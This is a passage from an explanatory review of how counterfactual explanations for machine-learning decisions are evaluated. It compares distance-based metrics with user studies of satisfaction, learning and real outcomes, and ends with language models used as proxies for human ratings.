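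The average quality ratings also varied little across the 85 counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. If individual scores for the same counterfactual have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 24 scores has a standard error of about 0.16, and chance would produce more than half of the variance in the averages. Even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would then correlate with the ratings at only about 0.67.

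One reason for the small variation may be that all the counterfactuals came from the prototype method. Benchmarks compare methods that differ much more. In the breast-cancer results of Moreira and colleagues, the average number of changed features ranged from 1.73 to 30. A metric that can't predict which of one method's counterfactuals people prefer might still distinguish between methods that different. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using these metrics to choose an explanation for one person than against using them to compare algorithms.

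The participants were also lay people judging cases that did not affect them. A cardiologist might reject a heart-disease explanation that these participants found satisfying, and a patient might care most whether the changes are possible, which none of the five questions covered.

### Whose effort does distance measure?

Distance might match people's choices better if it reflected what each person finds hard to change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with invented loan applications. They compared ordinary proximity with a weighted version:

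weighted proximity = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

The weight wᵢ is higher for features that the person finds harder to change. At the second bank in the loan example, option A (6,000 more income) had a distance of 0.06 when scaled by range, and option B (2,000 more income and 1,000 more savings) had 0.12. If the applicant finds income three times as hard to change as savings, A's distance becomes 0.18 and B's becomes 0.16, so B is now closer.

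In a pilot, 20 online workers each chose between two counterfactuals for each of 20 loan applications. In every pair, one option was closer by ordinary proximity and the other was closer by weights the researchers had set. The workers chose the option that was closer by ordinary proximity in about 64% of cases.

In the main study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated personal weights for 41 people from 25 choices each. In a second session, they showed each person 15 pairs in which ordinary proximity and that person's own weights favoured different options. People chose the option favoured by their own weights 80% of the time, so ordinary proximity matched only about 20% of their choices, compared with 64% in the pilot. Both studies used the same proximity metric but offered people different alternatives, so an agreement rate means little without a description of the options.

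Participants also had limits on the changes they would accept. One would not consider any change that required a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. A weighted sum can't represent such a limit, because a small enough change in other features can always compensate for exceeding it. Choudhury and colleagues proposed discarding every counterfactual that exceeds a personal limit and then choosing the closest remaining one by personal weights. This rule predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 93%, and they had developed the rule from the same study.

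An earlier study, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024), tested the assumption that people accept and act on the advice that requires the smallest change. According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary, willingness to accept the advice did not correlate with proximity or sparsity.

### Satisfaction, understanding and success

Domnich and colleagues looked for the qualities that make people satisfied with a counterfactual. They analysed ratings from 196 people, who scored 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. A linear model predicted satisfaction from the other seven ratings with an R² of about 0.72, even for counterfactuals it had not been trained on.

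Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors of satisfaction. A rating one point higher on either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction on a six-point scale, with the other ratings held equal. "Trust" here means the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. It has little in common with the computed trust score, which only compares distances. Without feasibility and trust, the remaining ratings still explained about 58% of the variation in satisfaction, and completeness was the most important of them.

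This R² is much higher than those of Liedeker and colleagues partly because the same person supplied both the predictors and the outcome, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. But the result also suggests what the formulas leave out. In one of the 30 counterfactuals, a divorced woman of 31 who worked 20 hours a week would earn above the average salary if she had a bachelor's degree. Only one feature changes, so the sparsity is the best possible, but no metric computed from the features given can show whether she has the time and money to study.

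Being satisfied with an explanation doesn't guarantee that a person understands the model. Domnich and colleagues cite one experiment in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but helped people predict the model's decisions no better than simpler explanations did. In another experiment they cite, counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust in the model.

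Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured learning with a game. Over 12 rounds, players fed a pack of imaginary aliens combinations of five plants, without knowing which plants mattered. Good combinations made the pack grow and bad ones made it shrink. After every second round, the game showed players a choice that would have done better. Half the players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other half saw only counterfactuals from the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues treated as plausible.

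They expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, because players would see realistic examples. The results for the 74 players they analysed went partly the other way:

| Outcome | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Pack size in the last two rounds | Larger | Smaller |
| Plants correctly judged relevant or not, out of 5 (2.5 by chance) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Average rating of the feedback's helpfulness | 3.70 | 3.64 |

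Only the difference in pack size was statistically significant, so the players who did better at the game were not measurably better at explaining it and did not find the feedback measurably more helpful. A benchmark based on satisfaction ratings would not have shown the advantage of the closest counterfactuals, and one based on plausibility would have ranked the plausible ones higher, although they helped players less.

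The effect was small, and quality checks removed 16 players from the plausible group but only 10 from the other, which could have affected the comparison. The result may also not extend to loan applicants, who know a good deal about their own finances and can't change them at will. The players knew nothing about aliens, so they had no sense of what was realistic, and they could change any plant freely.

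Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether explanations help people get better outcomes. Participants acted as career counsellors and chose courses for students who wanted to reapply for an internship. Some saw a counterfactual, and others saw reason codes, a list of the features that had counted most in the rejection. Both groups got students accepted about equally often. But when the course timetable made the counterfactual's suggestion slow to carry out, counsellors who saw counterfactuals chose plans that got students accepted later than those who saw reason codes. The algorithm that generated the explanations had no information about the timetable.

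In a later experiment, two counterfactuals led to a higher acceptance rate than reason codes, but participants still accepted later when the timetable was awkward. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least in all three experiments. Ranking the explanations by preference would have put reason codes last, even though their results in the main experiment were equal or better.

Tests with real applicants would be more convincing, but they are hard to arrange. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that these tests need a realistic situation in which a person feels unfairly treated by an automated decision about their own life.

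### Comparable scores and meaningful scores

Standardising a metric makes its scores comparable across papers, but only evidence about people can show that the scores measure usefulness. If every research team measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range and adding the results, they would all compute 0.06 for option A and 0.12 for option B. That agreement would not make A any easier for an applicant who finds it hard to earn more.

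Standardisation can still make that evidence easier to gather. When each paper defines proximity differently, a user study that supports one definition provides little evidence about the others. If papers shared a formula, a single study would be relevant to all the results that use it. But benchmark designers might adopt a formula before anyone has tested it on people, and developers might then spend years optimising for it.

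Some scores don't need human evidence. A computer can check whether a counterfactual produces the intended prediction and how often an algorithm returns one. Distance is also a fair measure of how well a search algorithm minimises distance. It needs human evidence only when a benchmark treats the closest counterfactual as the best explanation.

That evidence also has to match the explanation's purpose, since a metric that predicts learning in a game may not predict success in a second loan application. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) tests a questionnaire against separate judgements. One group of participants used the questionnaire to rate how easy explanations were to act on, and a second group compared the explanations in pairs. The two groups' judgements agreed, though the questionnaire may need changes for other domains.

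Questionnaires still require people, so researchers have started to use language models instead. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) used human ratings of counterfactuals to train and test models that predict such ratings. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how much effort a change would take. The best measures of effort in its tests learned from pairwise comparisons, but they outperformed the others only with the extra labels from language models. This approach could make it practical to collect human-like judgements for a large benchmark. However, a language model's ratings are only a proxy for people's judgements, and agreement with average human ratings wouldn't show that they predict what one applicant can do.
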